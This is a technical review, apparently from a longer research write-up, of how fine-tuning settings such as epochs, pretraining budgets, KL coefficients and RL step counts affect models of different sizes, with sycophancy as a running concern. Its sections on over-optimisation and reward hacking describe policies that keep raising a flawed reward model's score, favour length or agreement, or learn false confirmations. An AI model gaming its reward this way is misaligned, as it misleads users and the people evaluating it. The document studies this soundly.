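"The same data" is ambiguous in comparisons across model families, because each family splits text into tokens differently. In a third dataset, "support", 5,000 examples contain about 830,000 trainable tokens for Qwen3 and 650,000 for Llama. This difference mostly disappears within a family, but token counts vary much more across tasks. For Qwen3, 5,000 examples from the "docs" dataset contain about 15 million trainable tokens.

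### Repeated passes and memorisation

In a second epoch, a model trains on text it has already seen, and it can lower its loss by memorising examples without learning anything that applies to new ones. Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues measured how quickly models from 125 million to 13 billion parameters memorise training text in *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022). They counted a token as memorised if the model gave it the highest probability of being the next token.

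Tirumala and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer passes over WikiText-103, a dataset of about 103 million tokens, to memorise 90% of the text. The main runs used different learning rates for different sizes, which could have explained the result, so the researchers trained some of the models again across a range of rates. At any one rate, the larger models still reached 90% sooner.

Larger models also forgot less. In another experiment, models were trained once on a batch of new text and then went back to the usual data. The share of the new text that a model could still reproduce fell quickly, then levelled off at a higher value in larger models. If fine-tuning works the same way, larger models would retain more from even a single exposure to an example.

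That "if" matters because all these models started from random weights. Memorisation is also defined generously, as accuracy on the training text, so a model gets credit for every token it could have guessed anyway, and larger models guess better. The pattern was less clear for models that fill in masked words. On WikiText-103, the smaller ones reached low levels of memorisation faster, and the larger ones were faster only in reaching high levels.

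*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that most memorisation mechanisms form early in training and that later training largely refines and maintains existing memories. A pretrained model may therefore already have many of these mechanisms when fine-tuning begins, but this is an inference, because the study concerns memorisation during the original training.

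Larger models memorise faster, but that doesn't necessarily make them overfit sooner. Tirumala and colleagues found that larger models memorised more of the training text before their validation loss started to rise. There is still some evidence that a fixed number of epochs can be too many for large models. Hernandez and colleagues found that the best number of passes over their Python data was between one and ten, and that it generally fell as models grew.

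The epoch study by O'Neill and colleagues also suggests that large models don't overfit first. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 examples for one, two, four or eight epochs, with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, and added Qwen3-1.7B as a smaller comparison. Validation loss was lowest by about two epochs and then rose in every 8-billion-parameter case, by 40 to 120% on the harder tasks. It rose even faster in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, and they suggest that the small model exhausts the data sooner. Two sizes are thin evidence for a trend, and they did not run the sweep on any model larger than 8 billion parameters.

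New data was more useful than repetition. When the researchers replaced repeated passes over 5,000 examples with passes over 10,000 fresh ones, processing the same total number of examples, validation loss fell in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average. Having more data did not make longer training useful. In five of six cases, loss was lowest with 15,000 examples and two epochs.

Scores on the trained task did not track the loss; they held steady or rose through eight epochs, much like the human ratings in Ouyang and colleagues' supervised runs. But scores on IFEval, which tests general instruction-following, fell with more epochs in about half of the cases. In the worst example, full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B on the support data, the score fell from 0.73 after two epochs to 0.34 after eight. The untuned model had scored 0.78.

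Extra epochs keep changing a model well after the changes stop showing up in its task score, and the changes may not show up in validation loss either. In a single comparison on Qwen3-8B, one run held the learning rate constant for eight epochs and another let it decay. They finished with nearly the same validation loss (0.13 and 0.14), but their IFEval scores were 0.15 and 0.39. A sycophancy study that uses four or eight epochs at every size would be measuring models in this range, where side effects are large and depend on details of the schedule. One-epoch recipes, such as Schreiber and Goldstein's, at least avoid the complication of repeated text.

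### Pretraining tokens per parameter

The fine-tuning set is a tiny part of what a model has trained on, and the much larger pretraining set is often the same for every size in a family. Meta trained both the 7- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models on about 2 trillion tokens, which is about 286 tokens per parameter for the small model and 29 for the large one. According to a well-known 2022 estimate, training uses computing power most efficiently at around 20 tokens per parameter.

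Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, studied how such heavy pretraining affects later training. They took checkpoints saved during the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one on Anthropic-HH, a dataset for training assistants. They chose the best learning rate for each checkpoint.

More pretraining always gave a better model before fine-tuning, but not always after it. Once fine-tuned, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following, than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on standard reasoning and question-answering tests. Overall, it performed about as well as a fine-tuned model pretrained on only 1.5 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues call this *catastrophic overtraining*.

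The checkpoints came from one long run with a falling learning rate, so they differed in more than the amount of text. To remove this problem, the researchers pretrained their own small models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on between 4 and 128 billion tokens, and brought the learning rate down to zero each time. They then disturbed the models in two ways:

- They added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The more pretraining a model had received, the more the noise damaged its predictions of ordinary web text.
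- They fine-tuned the models on tasks such as mathematics, code and question answering at a fixed learning rate. The damage to web-text predictions again grew steadily with the amount of pretraining.

The noise experiment is a cleaner comparison than fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate, which does not guarantee that the weights move equally far in every model. Tuning the learning rate for each model helped in some cases, but on four of the six tasks shown, long pretraining still eventually made the fine-tuned model worse at predicting web text.

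A simplified model suggests why. In a two-layer linear network of width d, pretraining learns features one after another, starting with the strongest. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the pretraining loss by σ². If noise with variance γ² then hits every weight, the new feature also gives the noise something more to damage, which costs about 2dγ²σ. The net change is

2dγ²σ − σ²

This is negative, and so an improvement, as long as σ is greater than 2dγ². Later features are weaker, so σ eventually falls below this threshold and further pretraining makes the disturbed network worse. This happens sooner when the disturbance is larger.

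Springer and colleagues compared different amounts of pretraining at one model size. Applying their result across sizes assumes that tokens per parameter is the right quantity. If it is, the same update might disrupt small models more in a family pretrained on the same number of tokens, because they have had far more pretraining per parameter. This would work against the larger output changes that width can cause at a fixed learning rate. Their formula does not settle whether small models are more fragile, since the harm from noise also grows with width.

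The limited evidence on size loosely fits the assumption that the harm from further pretraining depends on tokens per parameter. In OLMo-1B, the harm appeared beyond 2.5 trillion tokens, or about 2,500 per parameter. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed no harm at up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per parameter. Llama 2 7B is also far below OLMo-1B's ratio, while Llama 3 8B, with 15 trillion tokens, is much closer at about 1,900 per parameter. In the small models, sensitivity to updates grew with every increase in pretraining, including increases that still left the fine-tuned model better off. Two sizes could therefore respond differently to the same update even if neither has reached the point of net harm.

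Shared token budgets complicate the scaling laws as well. Zhang and colleagues pretrained each model for English–German translation on about 280 billion tokens, which is 280 per parameter for the smallest model and 18 for the largest, so their size exponent combines the effects of model size and pretraining tokens per parameter. They tested earlier checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter model and found that more pretraining lowered the fine-tuned loss. This does not contradict the OLMo result, which appeared at roughly nine times as many tokens. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) fits a law with a "transfer gap", a limit on how much pretraining can help however long it continues, but it uses a single 2.8-billion-parameter model, so it does not show how the gap varies with size.

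Small models might also become rigid. Hernandez and colleagues found that their smallest models, with about a million parameters, did worse on large Python datasets when pretrained on text than when trained on Python alone. They describe the weights as having "ossified", though they had not tuned the training settings for these runs and thought that better tuning might fix the problem. Fragile and rigid models are both bad candidates for fine-tuning, but a same-recipe comparison would be misleading in different ways, because a fragile model loses abilities it had before and a rigid one fails to learn the new behaviour.

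### Training on text that another model wrote

Language models now write much of the text in some fine-tuning datasets. For the Baseten datasets, a model drafted each answer and revised it until it passed the evaluation. O'Neill and colleagues then trained models of every size on the same accepted answers. A model like the one that wrote such text is more likely to produce similar text itself than a much smaller model is.

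Take the extreme case, in which a model trains on its own samples and nobody filters them. Let π(y) be the probability it gives to reply y. The average push on the weights is

Σ π(y) ∇ ln π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇ 1 = 0

where ∇ is the slope with respect to the weights. The probabilities always sum to 1, so the pushes from different replies cancel and the first update has no preferred direction. If an evaluator throws out the bad replies, the cancellation is no longer exact, and what remains is the difference between accepted replies and all replies. The model learns what the filter selects for.

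Training a smaller model on the same accepted replies also pulls it towards the vocabulary, formatting and habits of the model that wrote them, in addition to whatever the filter selected. This happens because the smaller model's loss falls, on average, as its output distribution approaches the writer's. If the writer already tended to agree with users, the smaller model may acquire that tendency too.

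The pull on a small model is also stronger at each token. Suppose the writer gives a typical token in its replies a probability of 0.8 and a small model gives it 0.3, so their losses on that token are 0.22 and 1.20 nats. The gradient on the token's logit has a magnitude of 1 minus the probability, which is 0.2 for the writer and 0.7 for the small model. Because Adam rescales gradients, the small model's weights will not necessarily move 3.5 times as far, but they may still move further if its gradients point more consistently towards the writer's style.

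All of this follows from the loss function, but the size of the effect in practice has to be measured. The Baseten runs can't measure it because every size trained on the same text, written by the same model. O'Neill and colleagues list fine-tuning a reasoning model on another model's traces as future work. A good test would train each size on text from a small model and on text from a large one, with the same filter applied to both.

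With preference pairs, the DPO loss can fall by the same amount for two models even when training has changed one model's answers far more than the other's. The loss depends only on how much the probability of each reply has changed *relative to* the starting model. If training doubles the probability of the chosen reply and leaves the rejected one alone, the loss falls equally whether the chosen reply went from 20% to 40% or from 0.01% to 0.02%. The first case is more likely if the model resembles the writer of the reply. In that case, training has changed a fifth of the model's answers to that prompt, for a KL divergence of about 0.1 nats. In the second case, it has changed one answer in 10,000, for a divergence of about 0.00004 nats. Training may still alter the second model's usual answers indirectly, by shifting weights they also depend on, but the DPO loss on the pair does not measure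 that.

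## How a fixed KL penalty binds differently at different sizes

An RLHF recipe with β = 0.02 at every size subtracts 0.02 from each model's reward per nat of KL divergence from its starting model. How far a model moves under this penalty depends on how much reward it can gain by moving, which can vary with size. But many recipes set β so low that the run ends for other reasons long before the penalty has much effect.

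### The best policy for a given β

For a single prompt, RLHF looks for the policy π that maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the starting model. The solution has a closed form:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here r(y) is the reward for reply y, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. To check the solution, take logarithms, which gives r(y) = β ln[π*(y)/π₀(y)] + β ln Z, and put this in place of the reward. The objective becomes

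β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero only when π equals π*. The best policy is therefore the starting model with each reply reweighted by exp(r/β).

Suppose the Sydney prompt has only two possible replies, and the reward model wrongly scores the false confirmation one point above the correction. With β = 0.5, the optimum multiplies the odds of the false confirmation by exp(1/0.5), or 7.4, in any model. A small model that started at 20% ends at 65%, and a larger one that started at 5% ends at 28%. Their KL divergences are 0.47 and 0.28 nats, so the small model changed more, even though both runs used the same β and rewards and both reached their optimum. The larger model rarely gave the high-scoring reply at the start, so its replies varied less in reward and training could improve the penalised objective less.

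### How the spread of rewards sets the permitted change

Real replies receive many different scores. A useful approximation is that the scores of the starting model's replies to a prompt follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Multiplying that bell curve by exp(r/β) gives another bell curve with the same standard deviation, whose mean is μ + σ²/β. The reward gain at the optimum is therefore

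gain = σ²/β

The KL divergence between two normal distributions with the same standard deviation is the squared distance between their means, divided by 2σ². This gives

KL = (σ²/β)² / (2σ²) = σ²/(2β²)

The same value applies to the two models themselves, because the ratio π*/π₀ depends on a reply only through its reward.

The first two rows of the table use the same β for two models, one with twice the spread of the other. The last two rows change β for the model with the narrower spread.

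| σ | β | KL at the optimum (nats) | Reward gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 8 | 2 |

At β = 0.5, halving the spread cuts both the permitted divergence and the gain to a quarter. Halving β to 0.25 restores the divergence but leaves the gain at half that of the first model. Restoring the full gain takes β = 0.125, which raises the divergence to four times that of the first model. No choice of β makes two sizes with different spreads equal in both divergence and gain.

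The formula does not imply that larger models have a wider or narrower spread of rewards. Training has little variation to exploit if a capable model answers a prompt well nearly every time, as it might, or if a very weak model answers badly every time. Either model could vary more on prompts of moderate difficulty. Researchers can measure σ before training by sampling several of the starting model's replies to each prompt, scoring them and taking the standard deviation within each prompt. Differences in average score between prompts do not count, because adding a constant to the reward of every reply to a prompt leaves the optimum unchanged.

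The effect of β also depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every score has the same effect on the optimum as halving β, so β = 0.02 can be a much weaker penalty with one reward model than with another. Using one reward model for all sizes, as Ouyang and colleagues did for InstructGPT, keeps the scale the same, but the spread of scores can still differ between sizes.

Response length matters too, because KL divergence for a whole reply is a sum over its tokens. In the normal case, an optimum of 2 nats per reply averages 0.04 nats per token over 50 tokens and 0.005 over 400. If models of one size tend to write longer replies, the same β keeps them closer to the starting model at each token, unless their rewards also vary more. Some training code averages the penalty over tokens instead of summing it. For a 300-token reply, this divides the penalty by 300, so a coefficient of 0.02 acts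 like one of about 0.00007. Two papers can therefore report the same β for training runs with very different penalties.

### When β hardly matters

The normal approximation breaks down at the coefficients many recipes use. With σ = 1 and β = 0.02, it puts the optimum at 1,250 nats, with an average reward 50 standard deviations above the starting point. Real score distributions end well before that. In practice, a run with such a small β is likely to run out of training steps first, so the penalty matters through how much it slows the run.

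The same formulas give a rough answer. Eliminating β from them gives gain = σ√(2 × KL), which has the same square-root shape that Bai and colleagues observed during training. The next nat of divergence then buys σ/√(2 × KL) of reward and costs β. The penalty therefore cancels this share of the reward from the next nat:

β√(2 × KL)/σ

For a policy that has moved 12.5 nats, a KL penalty with β = 0.02 cancels 10% of the incentive to go further if σ = 1 and 20% if σ = 0.5. With β = 0.001, the shares are 0.5% and 1%. The share is still twice as large for the model with the narrower spread, but both shares are so small that the penalty is unlikely to explain a visible difference between sizes.

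Bai and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.001 and judged the penalty's effect to be very minor. At that value, even a divergence of 100 nats from the starting model lowers the reward by only 0.1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a score difference of 0.1 means that a labeller would prefer the higher-scoring reply 52.5% of the time.

These shares assume that training gets as much reward as possible from each nat of KL divergence, but reinforcement learning gets less. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that it used far more KL divergence than drawing many replies and keeping the highest-scoring one. When a run uses more divergence than it needs, the penalty can start to matter earlier than the formula suggests.

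Gao and colleagues also tested the penalty directly as part of their study of *over-optimisation*, which occurs when a policy keeps gaining reward from an imperfect reward model while the quality the reward is meant to measure stops improving or falls. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they replaced human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose score is called the *gold reward*. They trained smaller reward models on its preference labels and then trained policies against those smaller models. For the penalty experiment, they used a policy and a reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each and varied only the KL coefficient.

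The gold reward depended on how far the policy had moved, whatever the coefficient. A larger coefficient made the divergence level off sooner, and the gold reward levelled off with it, so the penalty acted much like stopping the run early. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the policy's score from the imperfect reward model but did not measurably improve the gold reward, which widened the gap between the two. Gao and colleagues therefore set the penalty to zero in all their other experiments, including a brief comparison of two policy sizes.

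If this holds generally, a fixed β can still train models of different sizes unequally, because it can stop one early while another is still changing. Comparing the models at equal KL divergence would account for most of this effect. But the experiment covers only one policy size, and Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to the other training settings, most of which they left at their defaults. PPO also limits how far each update moves the policy from its own recent version, so training is still constrained when β = 0.

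Many recent recipes for training models to reason, including DAPO (2025), omit the KL term. Without it, β cannot cause differences between sizes, and the learning rate, the number of steps and any limit on each update determine how far each model moves. A recipe that turns off one KL penalty may still include another. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) describe training code for their judge models that turns off the KL penalty in the reward but adds a separate KL term to the loss, with a coefficient of 0.00003. They note that this is not a zero-KL setup, although such a small coefficient probably has little effect.

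### A recipe that changed β with size

When Meta trained its Llama 2 chat models in 2023, it set the KL coefficient β to 0.01 for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models and to 0.005 for the 34- and 70-billion-parameter models. It gave no reason for the difference. Meta said it used the penalty to keep training stable and to reduce reward hacking, where a policy scores well with the reward model but badly with human raters.

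In the normal approximation, halving β at the same spread doubles the gain and quadruples the permitted divergence. If the larger models had half the spread, halving β would leave the divergence unchanged. Meta may have chosen the lower value for a reason like this, or because it gave better results in trials.

Its effect was probably modest. Meta *whitened* the rewards, which normally means rescaling them to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and said this helped balance them against the penalty. If σ = 1, then once a policy had moved 50 nats, the penalty would cancel about 10% of any further gain in reward at β = 0.01 and 5% at β = 0.005. Both percentages are too low if much of the variation in reward is between prompts, because σ should measure only the variation within a prompt.

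The rest of the PPO stage used the same main settings at every size: a constant learning rate of 10⁻⁶, batches of 512, and between 200 and 400 iterations, with early stopping based on held-out prompts. Other parts of the recipe did depend on size. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter reward model at a peak learning rate of 5×10⁻⁶ and the smaller ones at 10⁻⁵. Before PPO, it drew several replies to each prompt from the 70-billion-parameter chat model, kept those with the highest scores and fine-tuned models of every size on them, so the largest model learned from its own replies while the smaller ones learned to imitate a larger model. As a result, the models probably started PPO with differences that the choice of β could not correct, including in the spread of their rewards.

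### β in direct preference optimisation

The DPO loss comes from the same penalised objective, so a smaller β should in principle let the model move further from the reference model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, using Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model to summarise Reddit posts, then trained it for one epoch on about 92,000 pairs of summaries. They used seven values of β and three loss functions (DPO, IPO and SLiC). Everything else in the recipe stayed the same across sizes, including a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁷ and batches of 128. GPT-4 then judged how often each model's summary of a held-out post beat the one in the dataset.

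Under the same settings, the smallest model moved much further from its starting point than the larger ones and gained less from doing so. It showed signs of over-optimisation almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to over-optimisation and showed little or none under IPO. IPO penalises a model for widening the gap between the chosen and rejected replies beyond a set margin, whereas the DPO loss keeps falling, ever more slowly, as the gap grows.

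Over-optimisation occurred within a single epoch, before any data was repeated. Runs with a low β often performed best a quarter of the way through the epoch, then got worse as their KL divergence kept rising. Rafailov and colleagues fitted the win rates with a curve that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning, d(a − b ln d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are constants. The curve had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, and about the same error as a quadratic in d.

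Rafailov and colleagues also measured how strongly each model had learned to favour replies by length. For replies sampled from a trained model, they used length alone to predict how much training had changed each reply's log-probability, and recorded how much of the variation it explained. Length explained much more in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the two larger ones, and at every size it explained more when the KL budget was small. They suggest that a model with limited capacity or a small KL budget relies on the simplest features that separate good replies from bad ones. Agreement with the user could be another such feature, but they tested only length.

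This is fairly direct evidence that the same settings moved models of different sizes by different amounts, with the smallest model moving most. It does not show that β was responsible, because the learning rate and data were also the same across sizes, and either could have affected the smallest model more. Each configuration ran only once, on one main task, with models that were already dated by 2024. A further check on a different 2-billion-parameter model and a dialogue dataset found similar over-optimisation, but one model cannot confirm the trend with size.

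DPO adds a complication of its own, because β also changes how hard each update pushes. Let Δ be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one. The slope of the loss with respect to Δ has size

β / (1 + exp(βΔ))

The β in the exponent determines how soon the loss stops pushing the replies apart, so a small value lets Δ grow large. But the β in front scales every update, so a small value also makes each one smaller. At the start of training, when Δ is zero, the slope is β/2.

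Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, showed that these two effects can make the outcome rise and then fall with β. He assumed that training effectively stops once the slope drops below some tolerance τ, a number that lumps together gradient noise, learning-rate decay and the limited length of the run. Setting the slope equal to τ gives

Δ = (1/β) × ln(β/τ − 1)

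If β is below 2τ, the slope is too small from the start and the model barely moves. The final separation is largest when β is about 4.6τ and shrinks as β increases further.

To test the formula, Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate, using five random seeds for each of four values of β. The KL divergence was highest at β = 0.002, at 0.83 nats per token. It was 0.54 at β = 0.01, and at the smallest value, 0.0005, the model stayed close to its starting point. A finer sweep showed the same rise and fall, and he used it to estimate τ at about 0.0006.

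Plain gradient descent exaggerates the effect. Adam and AdamW rescale the gradient, which mostly cancels the factor of β that multiplies it, although Kruzhilov still found very weak updates under AdamW when β was extremely small. The Pythia experiments also used an optimiser that rescales gradients, which may be why lower β led to more divergence there, as expected.

τ may not be the same at every size. One update shifts the replies of different models by different amounts, and the noise in their gradients may differ too. A coefficient near the peak for one size could then fall in the dead zone for another. Kruzhilov's sweep used a single size, so this remains a conjecture. The training loss would not reveal the problem, since Kruzhilov found pairs of runs with different coefficients and nearly identical loss curves whose KL divergences differed several-fold.

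The two roles of β also help explain why published descriptions of it conflict. Rafailov and colleagues treat a small β as a large KL budget. *SP^2DPO* (2026) describes larger values as enforcing stronger updates and smaller ones as keeping the model closer to its starting point. The first description fits a run that gets close to its optimum, and the second fits one limited by the size of its updates. A researcher who wanted to weaken training for a larger model could therefore change β in the wrong direction.

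Some recent methods for choosing β adapt it to the training data, not to model size. *SP^2DPO* sets a separate coefficient for each preference pair, on the grounds that a critical safety violation and a minor difference in style should not count equally. Such a rule still gives every model size the same coefficients if all sizes train on the same pairs.

In their 2026 creative writing experiments, Raychev and colleagues used a default KL coefficient of β = 0.02 for Qwen3 policies from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They also tried five values from 0.002 to 0.1, but not every value at every policy size. They used online DPO, in which the policy writes two new replies to each prompt and a judge model picks the better one. The judge compares each pair in both orders, and the trainer discards pairs for which the two verdicts cancel out. A policy whose replies are all of similar quality would probably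 have more pairs discarded, so it would learn from fewer examples per prompt than a policy with more varied replies, even at the same β.

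## How far the same number of reinforcement learning steps moves each model

The same number of training steps can move two policies different distances from their starting models, even if they use the same batch size and so generate the same number of replies. Gao and colleagues trained policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter reward model, using PPO with no KL penalty. After the same number of steps, the larger policy had the lower KL divergence from its starting model.

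This matches the DPO experiments on Pythia, where the smallest model moved furthest. It conflicts with the simplest argument about width, which is that the outputs of wider networks change more at the same learning rate. The learning rates might explain the conflict. Gao and colleagues used one list of settings throughout, but the values that appear to be learning rates (0.0167 and 0.004) are too large for ordinary fine-tuning and are probably multipliers of each model's pretraining rate. OpenAI pretrained its larger GPT-3 models at lower rates, so the 6-billion-parameter policy may have taken smaller steps under the same listed setting. Gao and colleagues also compared only two sizes and note that they could have missed a trend.

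### Steps and distance

Without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Each update starts from the previous update's policy, so if the updates push in about the same direction, the total change in the policy is proportional to the number of steps. For small changes, KL divergence is proportional to the square of the change.

The Sydney prompt, with a starting split of 80% for the correction and 20% for the false confirmation, shows the second part. Moving one percentage point from the correction to the confirmation produces a divergence of 0.0003 nats, and moving two points produces 0.0012, about four times as much. Putting the two parts together gives

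KL ≈ c × t², or √KL ≈ √c × t

where c depends on the model and the recipe. If the updates pointed in unrelated directions instead, many would cancel, the total change would grow with √t and the divergence would grow only in proportion to t.

If a small policy has moved 16 nats after 1,000 steps and a large one has moved 4 nats, the square roots are 4 and 2. The large policy has therefore been moving half as fast, and needs about 2,000 steps to reach 16 nats. A researcher who assumed that divergence grows in proportion to steps would train it for 4,000 steps and reach about 64 nats. For this reason, Gao and colleagues use √KL as their measure of distance. They also treat it as additive when training continues over several rounds, though they call this a simplifying assumption.

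The square rule fails when a KL penalty makes the divergence level off or shrink. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) describes PPO runs of about 150 to 200 steps, with a penalty coefficient of 0.04, in which the divergence usually fell during the second half of training. Under the square rule, it would have quadrupled over that half.

How far a model moves also depends on the algorithm. Many recent recipes use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several replies to each prompt and scores each one against the group's average. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) compared GRPO with PPO and found that GRPO tended to move the policy much further from its starting model, although the finished models performed about equally well. The number of steps is therefore a poor guide to how far a model has moved unless someone measured the divergence during that run.

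### Reward gained over the same distance

Bai and colleagues found that the square-root relation between KL divergence and reward also held across policy sizes. When they trained and scored every policy with the same preference model, the plots of reward against √KL were roughly parallel lines. Larger policies started with higher scores but gained reward at about the same rate as √KL increased.

Bai and colleagues explain the straight lines by treating training as a small change to the policy. The starting model has not been optimised for this reward, so it is unlikely to be at a maximum of that reward, where small changes would barely affect the score. Away from a maximum, doubling a small change doubles the gain in reward. It also quadruples the KL divergence, as in the Sydney example, so the gain is proportional to √KL. They infer from the straight lines that the policy change stays small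 enough for this relationship to hold during most of RLHF.

The lines alone don't prove this, because the formula for normally distributed rewards, gain = σ√(2 × KL), where σ is the spread of the starting model's scores, gives the same straight line even for large changes. The slope is proportional to σ, so parallel lines would imply that σ is similar at every size, provided that training uses each nat of divergence about equally well.

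If the lines really are parallel, models that move the same distance gain the same reward, but models trained for the same number of steps may not. Suppose every policy gains 0.5 points of reward per unit of √KL. In the earlier example, the small policy has moved 16 nats after 1,000 steps and gained 2 points, while the large one has moved 4 nats and gained 1. A researcher comparing them then would conclude that RLHF helps the large model half as much. Training only the large model for another 1,000 steps would make the gains equal.

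Published results could contain this error. *Does RLHF Scale?* reports that, with a fixed 32-billion-parameter reward model and training strategy, the average improvement fell from 4.4% to 1.9% as the policy grew from 9 to 200 billion parameters. The larger policies may have moved less, or had less to gain at any given distance, or both. Gao and colleagues' results give some support to the second explanation, because their larger policy gained less gold reward than the smaller one, though gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for both.

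The evidence that the lines are parallel is also fairly loose. Bai and colleagues describe them as "roughly parallel" and do not report a fitted slope for each size. Their smaller policies were harder to stabilise, and they cut some runs short. They conjecture that a small model's slope and a large model's starting score could predict the large model's eventual reward. This prediction would also require a forecast of how far the large model will move, which the number of steps does not provide.

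### What larger models learn from each maths problem

Experiments on mathematical reasoning seem to show the opposite, with larger models gaining more from the same training. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on more than 50,000 problems. They trained both base models and versions that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions, and ran each configuration three times. A program checked each answer and gave a reward of 1 if it was correct and 0 otherwise. Every size used the same learning rate (10⁻⁶), batch size (512) and KL coefficient (0.001).

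They measured *test loss*, which here means the share of 500 held-out problems that a model gets wrong. For a model with N parameters and D training samples, they fitted

log L = −k(N) × log D + E(N)

where E(N) sets the height of the line and k(N), which they call learning efficiency, sets how steeply the loss falls with more data. The efficiency rises with size but approaches a ceiling:

k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

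N₀ is the model size at which efficiency reaches half its maximum, K_max. One fit for the base models gives K_max = 0.135 and N₀ = 11.5 billion parameters. The table applies these values to five of the model sizes.

| Parameters | k(N) | Fall in the share of wrong answers with ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.006 | 1% |
| 7 billion | 0.051 | 11% |
| 14 billion | 0.074 | 16% |
| 32 billion | 0.099 | 20% |
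| 72 billion | 0.116 | 24% |

Going from 7 to 14 billion parameters raises k by 45%, while going from 32 to 72 billion raises it by only 17%. The evidence for a ceiling on k is limited, because only one Qwen model, with 72 billion parameters, is larger than 32 billion. A fit that excludes this model gives a ceiling of 0.163 instead of 0.135, but still predicts the model's results well.

Tan and colleagues then trained four Llama 3 models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and found that the same formula fitted. The coefficients were lower than for Qwen. k was about 0.077 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 0.107 for the instruction-trained 72-billion-parameter Qwen, so two models of almost the same size can gain quite different amounts from the same recipe.

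Some of the rise in k comes from the way it measures progress. Suppose one model gets 95% of problems wrong and another gets 50% wrong, and training teaches each to solve another 5% of the problems. The first model's loss falls by about 5% and the second's by 10%, so the second has a higher k even though both learned to solve the same number of problems. Even in percentage points, however, the 72-billion-parameter model gains roughly nine times as much as the smallest from the same proportional increase in data, at the losses the trained models reached.

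It is also unclear whether larger models learn faster. In an appendix, Tan and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve that separates how much a base model can eventually improve from how much data it needs to get halfway there. The possible improvement in test loss rose from 0.07 for the 3-billion-parameter model to 0.33 at 32 billion, then fell slightly to 0.31 at 72 billion. The data needed to get halfway varied between about 3,600 and 5,900 samples, with no steady trend across sizes. These results suggest that larger models can improve more but don't need less data to get halfway, so "learning efficiency" may be a misleading name for k. The results are tentative because the curves use only the first 30% of each run.

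A small model might get less from each step partly because of how GRPO uses rewards. For each prompt, the algorithm samples a group of replies, subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If every reply is wrong, all the differences are zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the reward part of the update. With 16 replies per prompt, a model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail every attempt in 85% of groups, while a model that solves it 30% of the time will fail every attempt in fewer than 1%. Over the same number of steps, the weaker model will therefore have far fewer prompts to learn from in many of its updates.

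These percentages overstate the loss of signal, because GRPO gives rare successes more weight. A single correct reply in a group of 16 gets a score of 3.9 after the division, compared with 1 for each correct reply when half the group succeeds. Strong models also lose signal on very easy problems, since a group in which every reply is correct is as uninformative as one in which every reply is wrong. Whether a smaller or larger model gets more signal therefore depends on how hard the problems are.

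In Tan and colleagues' experiments, the number of steps mattered more than the number of different problems. When they held the total amount of training data constant, repeating a smaller set of problems up to 25 times did not significantly change the final loss, though repeating it 100 times led to overfitting. The 72-billion-parameter model did best when the models trained on equal amounts of data, but with equal compute, the 32-billion-parameter model was ahead at first because it could take more steps.

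Training improved performance on mathematics but barely changed it on code and science questions, and some of the larger models, particularly those with 14 billion parameters, got worse at logic puzzles. A researcher using this recipe to study a side effect such as sycophancy could not assume that the side effect would vary with k.

### An 8-billion-parameter model and a mixture-of-experts model

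*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) tested a recipe called ScaleRL on two models. One is a standard model with 8 billion parameters. The other is Llama-4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 experts that uses 17 billion parameters for each token. Both were trained without a KL penalty on maths problems with checkable answers.

Khatri and colleagues describe progress with an S-shaped curve:

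R − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of correct answers on held-out problems, R₀ is its starting value, and C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, in GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for an hour). A is the ceiling on R, C_mid is the compute needed for half of the eventual gain, and B controls how steep the curve is.

| Model | Ceiling A | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B |
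|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 0.710 | 4,242 | 1.65 |

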